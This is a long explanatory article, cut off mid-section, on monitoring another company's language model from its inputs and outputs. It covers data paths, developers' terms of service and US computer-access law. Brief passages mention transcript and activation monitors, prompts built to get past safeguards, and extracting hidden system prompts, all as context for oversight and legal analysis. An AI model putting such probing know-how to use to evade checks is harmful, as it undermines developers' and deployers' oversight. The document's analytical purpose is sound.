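# Monitoring another company's language model from its inputs and outputs: consent, law and what can be learned

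## What it means to watch someone else's model without changing it

Read-only monitoring means recording and analysing a model's inputs and outputs without altering, blocking or adding to them. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people who use a leading one never hold a copy of it. They send text over a network to computers that belong to the model's maker or to a cloud company. They cannot look inside the program, but they can keep what they sent and received, and have somebody study it.

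Businesses monitor another company's model because they may have to answer for what it tells their customers. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) warns other firms with the example of a 2024 case that left Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements. Researchers want independent evidence of how people use chatbots, because outsiders cannot check the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes the computer scientist Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Such monitoring raises the questions of whether the law requires consent from the company that made the model and how much anyone can learn from recorded inputs and outputs.

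### Reading, probing, filtering and looking inside

The word "monitoring" often has a much broader meaning than this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses it for any measurement of a system in operation, from the health of its servers to its effect on human flourishing.

Alamdari and her co-authors give a definition that fits the narrower sense. They treat the model as a black box M, which at each step t receives an input iₜ and produces an output oₜ = M(hₜ). Here hₜ = (i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …, iₜ) is the sequence of all inputs and outputs so far, including the new input. A monitor applies a function to that sequence to get a verdict, for instance "satisfied", "violated" or "not settled yet". Suppose a shop's assistant must not ship a product until the customer's payment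 has gone through. Software labels each point in the record (payment confirmed, product shipped) and checks the order of the labels. This doesn't change M, and it works equally well on old logs and live traffic.

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish passive observation from active probing, which means sending inputs to the system and studying its outputs. Someone who probes can choose the inputs and repeat them, whereas someone who reads a record has only the inputs that real users happened to type.

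The same paper describes filters, or "intervening monitors", that change a model's inputs or replace its outputs when they predict that the model is about to break a rule. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes by purpose between monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing, and enforcement, which steps in to limit it. A single product can do both. Cloudflare offers a relay service that sits between applications and models, and its *Logging* documentation says that a customer's data-protection rule can carry the action FLAG or the action BLOCK. Only FLAG counts as read-only monitoring, because it leaves the message alone and adds a note to the log. If a manager reads the flagged messages and switches the chatbot off an hour later, the monitoring was still read-only, because switching the chatbot off is a separate act by someone with authority over it.

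Finally, an investigator might inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text). This can reveal things that a transcript, the stored record of an exchange, does not. In one test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), each method was given only a user's prompt and had to predict features of the reply, such as whether a request for a dad joke would get a greeting first or go straight to the set-up line. Over 489 such questions, "activation oracles", which work from the model's activations, did better than every other method, including transcript monitors. But they need access to the model's internals, which for a closed model requires the cooperation of whoever holds the weights.

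### The parties, and the path of one request

A travel agency might build a booking assistant on Claude, Anthropic's model, and rent the model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Anthropic is the developer, the company that trained the model. Amazon is the host, the company that runs it for others over a network. The agency is the deployer, the company that builds the model into its own product. The customer who types to the assistant is the user. The monitor is whoever reads the record and judges it, and may be a person, a company or software.

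The roles of developer, host and deployer often overlap. When somebody opens ChatGPT in a browser, OpenAI fills all three. But Ansari warns against assuming that one company does, since the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it.

Now suppose the customer asks to move her flight to Friday because her father is going into hospital. Her father isn't taking part in the chat. Like anyone a user mentions, he has interests of his own but no say in what the user types.

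Her message goes first to the agency's server. Software there adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer does not see), the earlier turns of the chat, and a list of tools the model may call, such as a flight search. Together with her message, these make up the full prompt. It may then pass through an API gateway, which relays calls from one program to another through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on Amazon's machines. Before it returns anything, it may produce hidden reasoning, which is text that the developer withholds or only summarises.

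The model may first return a tool call, such as a structured request to search for Friday flights. The agency's software runs the search and sends the result back to the model as a new input, and the model then writes an answer for the customer. Her one question has produced two exchanges with the model, but she sees only the final answer. A record copied from her browser therefore differs from one copied from the agency's server.

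### Where a monitor can take a copy

The agency's own application log is the most direct place to observe the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, treats the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) as ordinary metadata. Message contents, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, with a warning that messages are likely to contain personal information. A deployer can therefore keep a standard log and have no text to monitor. The standard has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that answered, for example "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". It also warns that the provider's name in the log may be wrong, because some hosting platforms pass on models from other companies.

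Cloudflare's gateway, by contrast, stores prompts and replies by default. Customers can turn logging off, or drop the text of a single request while keeping its time, cost and token counts.

If employees use a chatbot's business edition, the employer may have no record of the conversations on its own servers, so the workspace administrator has to get one from the developer. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes such an export for the Enterprise and Edu editions of ChatGPT. Only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages. The export includes chats that an employee has locked with a PIN, and OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes an equivalent for Claude Enterprise that covers prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. For work sessions, such as those in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the export leaves out the model's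 thinking and the tool definitions, and replaces images with placeholders.

This route has large gaps. Anthropic's export includes no message text from traffic that a company sends with an API key and, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, it excludes sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. The travel agency could not use it at all. This copy also differs in principle from the ones in a log or a gateway, because the developer built the way to get it and decides what it contains.

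A browser extension, a small add-on program, can copy a chatbot conversation on the user's own computer. The security company Koi reports that one extension, Urban VPN Proxy, inserted a script into a chatbot's page when the user opened it. The script wrapped the browser's functions for network requests, so every request and reply on the page passed through it before the browser displayed anything.

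Users can also request their own history and share it. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a ChatGPT history obtained this way contains what the user typed, the replies, identifiers, times, the model used and the status of each response.

| Place of the copy | User's words | System prompt | Reply | Tool calls | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application log (OpenTelemetry) | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in, inside the messages | Model names, token counts, settings |
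| API gateway (Cloudflare) | Yes, by default | Yes, if the application sends one | Yes, by default | Yes, if they pass through | Provider, time, tokens, cost |
| Administrator's export (Claude Enterprise sessions) | Yes | Not listed | Text only | Calls and results, cut at 10,000 bytes by default | User, organisation, times |
| Browser extension (Urban VPN Proxy) | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Conversation ID, time, platform, model |
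| Donated history (ChatGPT) | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | IDs, time, model, status |

The system-prompt column matters most for judging the model. If the travel assistant refuses to discuss refunds, the agency can check whether its system prompt includes an instruction to refuse. A researcher who has only the customer's copy of the conversation cannot tell whether the refusal came from the agency's instructions or from the model itself.

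### Five cases

In case A, a company has a second model read its own API traffic. The travel agency keeps its log and has another model search it, say for refund rules that the assistant made up. Nobody outside the agency needs to be involved, but if the second model runs on another company's machines, that company also receives the customers' words. The agency may be able to avoid this by running a small model itself. Alamdari and her co-authors found that small models matched or beat leading models that judged the whole record themselves, when the small models only labelled events and a formal checker tracked their order. That result concerns rules about sequence and timing, though, and would not carry over to every kind of fault.

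In case B, the company sends the same traffic to an outside monitoring firm. This is an established trade, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists many commercial tools for generative AI, including LangSmith, New Relic and Splunk. Developers promote some of these services themselves. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* names more than fifty outside products. One of the firms, eSentire, monitors customers' Claude use around the clock, and another, Global Relay, archives conversations for companies that must keep records under financial rules. Anthropic evidently has no general objection to outsiders reading what Claude writes. But these firms use a channel that Anthropic built and can close, so their access does not establish that anybody may do the same with a copy of Claude from elsewhere.

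Case C is a research group that collects chats from users who donate them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who got their chat histories from OpenAI using the right of access in European data protection law, and paid them for the files. They collected about 138,000 conversations with 825,000 turns, each consisting of one prompt and its reply. The researchers did not collect the file with names and contact details, though the conversations can still identify people. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Software replaced details such as names and places with generic labels when the conversations arrived.

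Researchers can also gather chats with consent by running their own chatbot, as they did for WildChat, an earlier dataset. Their chatbot ran on OpenAI's models, which made them deployers as well as monitors. Karnam and colleagues object that people who know in advance that researchers will see their chats may write differently. Donated histories largely avoid this problem because users agree to share their chats after writing them, but they bring a different bias because not everyone agrees to donate. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which collected chats with the companion service Character.AI, found that donors had used chatbots for longer than non-donors and disclosed more about themselves.

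In case D, a researcher sends the same prompts every day and compares the replies. This is active probing, included here as a contrast to read-only monitoring. The record contains only the researcher's prompts and the model's replies, so it raises almost no concerns about users' privacy. But the researcher has to be a customer, and the developer can see the pattern and close the account.

Case E is a browser extension that copies chats without the user's knowledge. Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy and seven related extensions, with over eight million users between them, had been doing this since an update on 9 July 2025, and The Star's *Cybersecurity experts warn that this browser extension is selling your chats* (2025) carried the allegation to a wider public that December. Browsers install such updates automatically, and the only way to stop the copying was to remove the extension. The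 publisher had not been wholly silent. New users saw a prompt that mentioned "ChatAI communication", and the privacy policy disclosed that prompts went to marketing analytics. People who had installed the extension before the update never saw that prompt, and they are the users whom case E has in mind. (A browser extension need not work like this. The Character.AI study used one too, but it ran at the participant's request and let people strike out passages before they submitted anything.)

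Case E is read-only monitoring by the definition above, because the extension did not change the text of any chat. "Read-only" describes only the technique, and this kind of monitoring may still wrong the person using the model.

### The argument that no developer consent is needed

The case for doing without the developer's permission has three premises:

1. No contract that binds the observer forbids the analysis.
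2. The observer obtained the text without unauthorised access, and the text is not a protected secret.
3. The consents that the law demands belong to the people in the conversation, not to the developer.

According to this argument, if all three hold, there is nothing for the developer to consent to or refuse. The argument assumes that people may study what they lawfully have unless a rule forbids it, so anyone who claims a veto must justify it.

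The premises have to hold for a particular observer and a particular copy. The travel agency in case A had to accept somebody's terms of service to get the model, and those terms may restrict what it does with the replies. The research group in case C may not have accepted any terms to receive a user's file, but the user did, and the researchers probably have accounts of their own. On the second premise, an agency reading its own log is in a different position from someone who has extracted instructions that a developer meant to keep hidden.

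The third premise looks simplest in the flight example. The customer spoke, the sensitive fact is her father's health, and Anthropic does not appear in the example. A critic could answer that half of the words came from the model, running on machines that a host controls, and that a company whose system answers is a party to the conversation.

The conclusion also does not establish that monitoring is permitted. In case E, the user has not consented, and written approval from every developer on Koi's list would not substitute for the user's consent.

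## What developers' terms of service allow and forbid

The first premise of the argument was that no contract binding the observer forbids the analysis. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms support this premise when the analysis involves only reading. Neither company's consumer or business terms prohibit studying the text that a customer has sent and received. They do restrict how people get text out of the service, what they build from it and, in places, what they announce about it, so a monitor that never alters a message can still break them.

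### Which contract applies

The contract that covers use of a model depends on how people access it. Anthropic has one set of terms for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and another for customers of its API and its Team and Enterprise plans. An employee who buys Claude Pro for herself and uses it at work is under the individual terms, even if her employer has an Enterprise contract.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which applies to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, took effect on 1 January 2026. The current edition of OpenAI's agreement with businesses took effect the same day, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms with software and still found that date on the agreement in October 2026. OpenAI's edition for US government customers, approved on 30 April 2026, repeats word for word the list of restrictions in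 an earlier edition of the business agreement, the OpenAI Services Agreement of May 2025.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* took effect on 8 October 2025. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas.

| Subject | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, businesses (2025) | Anthropic, individuals | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of outputs | User | Customer | User, if she keeps to the terms | Customer, with a similar condition |
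| Reverse engineering | Barred | Barred, including model extraction | Barred | Barred |
| Automated extraction | Barred | Barred unless the service permits it | Scraping barred, and most automated access | No separate clause |
| Competing products | No competing models from outputs | Same, with an exception for in-house classifiers | No competing products or services | No competing products or services |
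| Accounts and keys | No sharing of accounts | No sharing of logins, no transfer of keys | No sharing of logins or keys | No resale without approval |

### Who owns the text

OpenAI and Anthropic both give up ownership of their models' replies, which could plausibly have given them a say over who studies the replies. OpenAI agrees with its business customers that they own all output, and transfers to them whatever rights it has in it, "if any". That qualification is sensible because it is doubtful how far copyright protects machine-written text. Anthropic makes its transfer subject to the customer's compliance with the terms, so it might argue that it keeps its rights when a customer is in breach. In the same clause, however, Anthropic also disclaims any rights it receives to customers' content.

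The owner of a text can still promise not to use it in certain ways, and OpenAI's customers promise not to use output to develop competing models. The ownership clauses also settle ownership only between the developer and its customer. The travel agency may own the assistant's reply about Friday flights as far as OpenAI or Anthropic is concerned, but this gives it no extra right over what its own customer wrote about her father's illness.

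Under OpenAI's terms, too, customers own the output from their own accounts but not the replies that the model generates for other users. If a research group receives ChatGPT histories from donors, then as between the donors and OpenAI, the donors own the outputs. The group needs the donors' permission to use the text, and OpenAI has kept no ownership right that would let it refuse. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make exceptions to this ownership. They withhold rights in ChatGPT's recorded voice, bar users from distributing it as a sound file, and exclude material that an outside app supplies to a chat. A donor who has spoken to ChatGPT therefore has a stronger legal basis for giving researchers a transcript than a recording.

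### Clauses that could reach a monitor

The OpenAI agreement of 2025 defines reverse engineering to include decompiling and "model extraction or stealing attacks". The definition also covers customers who "otherwise attempt to discover the source code or underlying components of the Services", except where the law does not allow such a restriction. Model extraction means sending a model many prompts and using the replies to reconstruct it or train a copy, which a travel agency does not do when it checks its log for invented refund rules.

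The catch-all ban on trying to discover underlying components is harder to apply. Suppose the agency's monitor finds that replies became shorter and more cautious overnight, and the agency concludes that OpenAI has put a new filter in front of the model. Arguably, the filter is an underlying component and the agency has tried to discover it. The clause should probably be read more narrowly, because it lists methods for taking a product apart or copying it, and noticing a filter's effects does neither. But the wording doesn't rule out the wider reading, and a monitor that tries to reconstruct hidden reasoning or instructions comes closer to breaching the clause than one that only judges answers.

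Anthropic forbids its business customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" but does not define either verb. Its terms for individuals also forbid reducing the service "to human-readable form". That phrase suits software delivered as machine code and can hardly cover reading Claude's replies, which are already human-readable.

The rules on extraction depend on how the data is copied. OpenAI forbids individuals to extract data or output "automatically or programmatically". A user who copies 200 of her own chats into a document by hand complies with this, but if she uses a browser extension to copy them, she probably does not, even though the researcher receives the same text. Downloading them with OpenAI's own export function is hard to call a breach. Business customers have more freedom, because their agreement allows any extraction the service permits, and APIs are designed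 to return data to the customer's software.

Anthropic's individual users may not scrape the service, and they may not access it by automated means without an API key or Anthropic's permission. A script that opens Claude's website every morning and types a test question would break the second rule. Software that analyses saved chats on the user's computer wouldn't break that rule, because it never contacts the service.

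Outside monitors should work from copies of the text, because both companies restrict account sharing. OpenAI's business customers may not share login credentials, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. Individual users of either company's services may not let anyone else use their accounts. A researcher who logs in to a donor's account to collect chats therefore puts the donor in breach. A monitoring firm that asks for its client's API key creates a similar problem, which it could avoid by asking for a daily copy of the log.

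Confidentiality clauses are unlikely to stop a customer from sharing its prompts and the model's replies with a monitoring firm. These clauses oblige each party to protect what the other discloses in confidence, and a developer might argue that it disclosed the replies. Anthropic's terms rule out that argument by naming prompts and replies as the customer's confidential information. OpenAI's definition of confidential information also includes them, but doesn't specify whose they are. It would be odd, though, if a customer that owns its outputs and may build a public chatbot from them had to keep them secret for OpenAI's sake. However, OpenAI treats the security audit reports it gives business customers on request as its own confidential information, so a customer could not simply pass them to a monitoring firm along with its logs.

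Business customers of OpenAI should be most careful when they publish their findings. Under the 2025 agreement, neither party may make "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission, or use the other's name in its media or marketing. Suppose the travel agency built its assistant on an OpenAI model and wants to announce that the model invented refund rules in three chats out of a hundred. The monitoring was allowed, but the announcement would reveal that the agency is a customer of OpenAI, so it may need OpenAI's permission. Anthropic's publicity clause lets Anthropic name its customers unless they opt out, and places no matching limit on what customers may publish.

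The broadest clause, in Anthropic's terms for individuals, forbids any use of the service that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes the company, its users or anyone else to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this would cover a journalist who uses Claude to find and publish its faults. Because the clause covers how people access and use the service, it applies more clearly to someone who sets out to collect embarrassing replies than to someone who later hands over chats about homework and recipes. It is the only clause in the four contracts that could make the developer's consent matter simply because the results are unwelcome.

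### Selling a monitor trained on outputs

A firm that sells monitoring software often wants to train it on real examples. The software is commonly a classifier, a model that labels text, for example as "invented policy" or "no fault found". The OpenAI agreement of 2025 bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", but only if the customer does not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties.

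The clause bans only models that compete with OpenAI, and the exception permits some models that the ban would otherwise cover. A firm may sell a classifier trained on OpenAI's outputs without relying on the exception if the classifier does not compete with anything OpenAI offers.

The agreement does not define competition, so it is hard to know whether a monitor competes with OpenAI. A monitor that outputs labels such as "invented policy" is no substitute for ChatGPT, but OpenAI evidently thought that some classifiers might compete, since it made an exception for them. OpenAI also has its own tool for checking text, the moderation API. Its terms for certain government customers require them to moderate their applications with this API "or an alternative moderation tooling". A monitor could therefore compete with an OpenAI product, but OpenAI also expects some customers to use other companies'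 monitors.

Even if the monitor competes, the travel agency could still train a classifier on its own log and run it on its own traffic. The monitoring firm could not provide one to clients, because selling a copy counts as distribution, and running the classifier on the firm's own servers for paying clients makes it commercially available. A monitor that writes long explanations of what went wrong might be forbidden for a separate reason, since its main purpose may no longer be to classify.

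Whether the ban applies also depends on whose outputs the firm used. The agreement defines output as what the service returns to a customer's own inputs and those of its end users. If the firm generated 50,000 practice conversations on its own OpenAI account, the ban applies to it directly. If it trained on the travel agency's logs, the outputs are the agency's, and the firm's own contract with OpenAI does not seem to cover them. OpenAI's complaint would then be against the agency, arguing that supplying the logs was itself a use of output to develop a competing model. The agency would answer that it had not developed a model.

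Anthropic's terms forbid business customers from accessing the service "to build a competing product or service" and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. The restriction covers products that contain no model, and it has no exception for classifiers. But it depends on why the customer accessed the service. An agency that used Claude to book flights, and only later passed on its old logs, did not access Claude to build a monitor. That defence is weaker for an agency that sends new logs every night under a contract to help train a monitor.

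OpenAI's business terms of August 2023 already included the exception, with the same condition about distribution (OpenAI, 2023), and the government edition of April 2026 repeats the 2025 wording. The current commercial agreement therefore probably includes it too.

The firm can avoid the problem by training only on users' prompts and human labels, since prompts are not output. It can also fine-tune one of OpenAI's own models, meaning train it further on chosen examples, because a second exception covers customisation through OpenAI's services and has no condition about distribution. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain a similar allowance for its own fine-tuning service. However, a monitor built by fine-tuning may be checking a model from the same company that owns the model it runs on, and that company can withdraw the model it runs on.

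The firm can also use outputs from a developer with looser rules, because the rules vary. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini API barred customers from using the service to develop competing models and from trying to extract or replicate its components. That year DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, expressly allowed users to train other models on its outputs. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models also allowed this, on condition that anyone who distributed the resulting model put "Llama" at the start of its name.

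### Where the terms take monitoring for granted

OpenAI makes its business customers solely responsible for judging whether output is accurate and appropriate for their purpose. Anthropic does the same and mentions human review where appropriate. Customers can't judge output without examining it, so it would be strange for the same contracts to forbid them from doing so.

The terms for workplace products go further. Under OpenAI's service terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to access, share and remove their colleagues' content and see logs of how those colleagues use the product. The customer must obtain any consent this requires from end users. Anthropic requires Team and Enterprise customers to tell users that the customer can access and control their data, and makes those customers responsible for any consent required by law. Neither company reserves a right to approve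 what an administrator reads. The only consent mentioned in these clauses is the users', as one would expect from the third premise of the argument.

If someone registers a personal account with a work email address, OpenAI may move it into the employer's business account, where an administrator can read its contents. Anthropic has a comparable rule. Both companies provide for notice to the user, but either may skip its own notice if the employer has already given one.

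The strongest example is OpenAI's terms for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The November 2026 version of its service terms makes users responsible for the actions that agentic features take for them. Users must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including "reviewing actions and communications", so monitoring these products is a contractual duty.

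Developers also reserve the right to monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic may designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review what customers send and receive, even if it had promised a customer not to retain data. The same applies to customers who use those models through Amazon's or Google's cloud. A travel agency that promises its customers that nobody else will read their chats would have to check whether it is using a Covered Model.

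### Benchmarking, and Anthropic's quarrel with OpenAI

Benchmarking means running a model through a set of test questions and comparing its score with those of other models. It is active probing rather than read-only monitoring, but the two often serve the same purpose, and the same contract clause sometimes covers both. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents of nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They found that six had terms that either explicitly restrict benchmarking or prohibit competitive use in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

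The figure of six includes both express bans on benchmarking and bans on competing products. An express ban is clear, but a researcher facing a ban on competing products has to guess whether publishing a comparison counts, and her guess will depend on who employs her. The OpenAI and Anthropic restrictions described above are bans on competing products and do not mention benchmarking. A university group that publishes scores is not building a rival to Claude and would have a good defence against a complaint, while a company that sells a rival model would have a much weaker one. Abraham and Bucknall also relied on a single rater, with a co-author checking whether the evidence supported the scores, and the judgement that a clause "may" discourage evaluation leaves room for disagreement. Their count measures what the terms could deter, not how many evaluations they have deterred.

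In August 2025 the magazine Wired reported that Anthropic had enforced such a clause against a rival by cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard practice in the industry and served to measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic said that it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

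Both companies accepted that a competitor may test Claude, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had done more than that. The case is awkward for outside monitors because Anthropic itself judged that OpenAI had broken the contract and cut off its access, without needing a neutral party to decide first.

### Why developers want these limits

Developers mainly worry that competitors will copy their models through distillation, which means collecting a large number of replies from a strong model and training another model to imitate them. This can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, so if competitors could do it freely, the company that paid for the original research would have trouble recovering its costs. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek.

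Developers also have security reasons for these restrictions. Someone testing a model's safeguards sends much the same prompts as someone trying to defeat them, and the developer cannot see either person's intentions. Bans on scraping and shared logins protect users whose chats could otherwise leak in bulk. The browser extensions in case E illustrate the purpose of these rules.

Most of these objections apply only weakly to a monitor that reads an existing log. It sends the model no extra prompts and tests no safeguards, and nobody could rebuild the model from a list of conversations with faults in them. The privacy concern is serious, but it is about protecting users rather than the developer.

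Developers still have reason to worry about copying, because a log of a million good replies is as useful to somebody training a competing model as it is to a monitor. A developer that sees a customer pass such a log to another company cannot tell how that company will use it. This is a decent reason to restrict what people do with the text, but not to restrict reading it. A monitoring firm can address the concern by promising its client that it will train nothing on the log and will delete it after a set period. Copying also doesn't explain Anthropic's clause about reputational harm, which protects a different interest.

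### Whom the terms bind, and what a breach costs

A contract binds the people who accepted it, so a monitoring firm with no OpenAI account is not bound by OpenAI's terms, even if it reads ChatGPT's replies. Its client is bound, and the terms sometimes restrict helping others. OpenAI forbids individual users to assist anyone with reverse engineering, and Anthropic forbids them to help another person use its service in any of the prohibited ways. Under California law, which governs most of these contracts outside Europe, a company can also sue a third party, such as the monitoring firm, that knowingly induces a customer to break its contract.

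The travel agency rents Claude through Amazon, and Anthropic requires customers who use a cloud platform to comply with that platform's policies and agreements as well as Anthropic's own terms. The agency therefore needs to check both companies' terms to confirm that it may send its logs elsewhere.

The most likely penalty for a breach is loss of access. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is violating the use restrictions, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. OpenAI may suspend a customer for violating the agreement or its policies, but must reasonably try to give notice. Either company can also terminate the contract if the customer does not fix a material breach within thirty days. A suspended customer gets no new replies but keeps any logs it already holds. OpenAI generally deletes customer content within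 thirty days of the contract's end, so a company that relied on OpenAI to store its conversations could lose them.

Under the OpenAI agreement, neither side can normally claim for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaches the restrictions loses that protection. A separate clause still limits total damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. That limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees or indemnities (promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues). If the travel agency had paid $30,000 for an OpenAI model in those twelve months and honestly misread the clause on competing models, OpenAI could recover at most $30,000. If a firm understood the clause and sold its classifier anyway, OpenAI might argue that this was wilful misconduct and so not subject to the limit.

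Anthropic's business terms are milder. They exclude indirect losses even when the customer has broken the use restrictions, and lift the twelve-month limit on liability only for indemnities. Its terms for individuals limit Anthropic's own liability to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more. But users must cover Anthropic's losses, including lawyers' fees, from any breach "or alleged breach" of the terms, with no stated limit. If a student donates her Claude chats to researchers, her liability is therefore less limited on paper than that of a company that sends its logs to a monitoring firm, though a court might well refuse to enforce such a one-sided promise against her. OpenAI's terms for individuals require an indemnity only if the user is a business or organisation.

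Large customers can negotiate better terms. OpenAI's terms for the US government omit the usual clause requiring the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and disputes over suspension follow the government's own procedure for contract disputes.

It is doubtful how much of this a developer could enforce. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), observed that people routinely broke such terms and that developers had suspended some accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction. They thought the legal basis was weak. Copyright probably does not protect most of what a model writes, so the developer has only a contract claim. Federal copyright law may override that claim if it in effect recreates a right to control copying. A US appeals court accepted an argument of this kind in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the lyrics site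 Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying lyrics. Other courts have upheld contracts that restrict copying, so a monitor could not rely on this defence.

The developer would also have to discover the breach and prove what it lost. It can see when a customer sends the same test prompts every day, but not when a customer reads old logs on its own computers, and even if it could, it would struggle to put a figure on the damage. The wording of the terms is also vague. Courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that drafted the contract, but Anthropic's terms try to prevent this by stating that neither party counts as the drafter. Because both companies send most disputes to private arbitration, a ruling on what "compete" means might never become public. This uncertainty favours the developer, because a customer that depends on a model every day has more to lose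 from a suspension than it could gain by winning the argument.

### The five cases under these terms

In case A, Anthropic's terms don't stop the travel agency from having a second model read the agency's own traffic. The second model's terms may matter more. If the agency uses an OpenAI model, it has to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, prohibit using the service to monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. Searching for refund rules that Claude invented should be fine, but searching for customers who mention an illness in the family could breach the agency's contract with OpenAI, even though the conversations are Claude's.

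Anthropic's terms also allow the agency to send its log to an outside firm (Case B), though Amazon's terms may restrict this. The firm should work from a copy of the text and not use the agency's keys. Problems arise if the firm also uses the log to train a product for other clients.

What the terms require of the research group in case C depends largely on how it obtains the chats. The participants in Karnam and her colleagues' study got their files from OpenAI, so nobody had to extract them with a script. An extension that gathered the same ChatGPT histories would fall under the ban on automatic extraction, even with the donors' full agreement. Researchers who run their own chatbot, as the WildChat team did, take on the duties of a business customer, including responsibility for getting the necessary consents from end users.

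Case D, the daily test prompts, is the most likely to breach contract terms. Sending the prompts through an API is ordinary paid use, but sending them by script through Claude's website would break the rule on automated access. Prompts designed to get past safeguards would break both companies' rules by either route. A researcher employed by a competing developer might also face what happened to OpenAI in 2025.

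In case E, the user promised OpenAI not to extract output automatically, and she is responsible for everything that happens under her account. But the extension's publisher may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. Any effective claim against the publisher would have to rest on something other than this contract.

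## When observation becomes unauthorised access or the taking of a secret

The second premise of the argument was that the observer obtained the text without unauthorised access, and that the text is not a protected secret. A customer that breaks a contract usually loses its account or some money, but breaking a computer-access law can be a crime, and a court can order anyone who takes a trade secret to pay heavy damages. Most read-only monitoring breaks neither kind of law because the monitor reads a copy that the customer already holds. The difficult cases concern how the customer got that copy, and what happens when someone prompts a model to reveal instructions that its operator meant to hide.

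### Authorisation in American law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue under the Act. A company that sues must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

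The Act does not define "authorization", but it defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information that one "is not entitled so to obtain". Prosecutors long took this to cover people who used a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden. On that reading, an employee could commit a federal crime by breaking the office computer policy.

In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that a person breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down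 inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it, and a bad motive does not change that. Van Buren could enter the database, so he had not committed this crime. The majority also objected that, on the government's reading, guilt would depend on whether an employer had phrased its rule as a limit on use or on access.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* also notes that the Court did not state how a wrongdoer must get round a gate. A developer could therefore still argue that a ban on automated access is a gate, while a ban on building competing products is only a limit on use.

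A trial court in Washington had already rejected most of that argument in Sandvig v. Barr (2020). The plaintiffs were academics who wanted to test whether job websites discriminate by race and gender. They planned to give the sites false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. Judge John Bates concluded that the Act "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites", according to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the plaintiffs' plan was very similar to testing a chatbot under an invented persona.

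LinkedIn had ordered hiQ, an analytics company, to stop copying public profiles from its site. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read "without authorization" as not applying to sites that generally require no permission, even if the owner has refused a particular visitor. The judges thought that Van Buren supported this view, although that case had concerned the other half of the statute.

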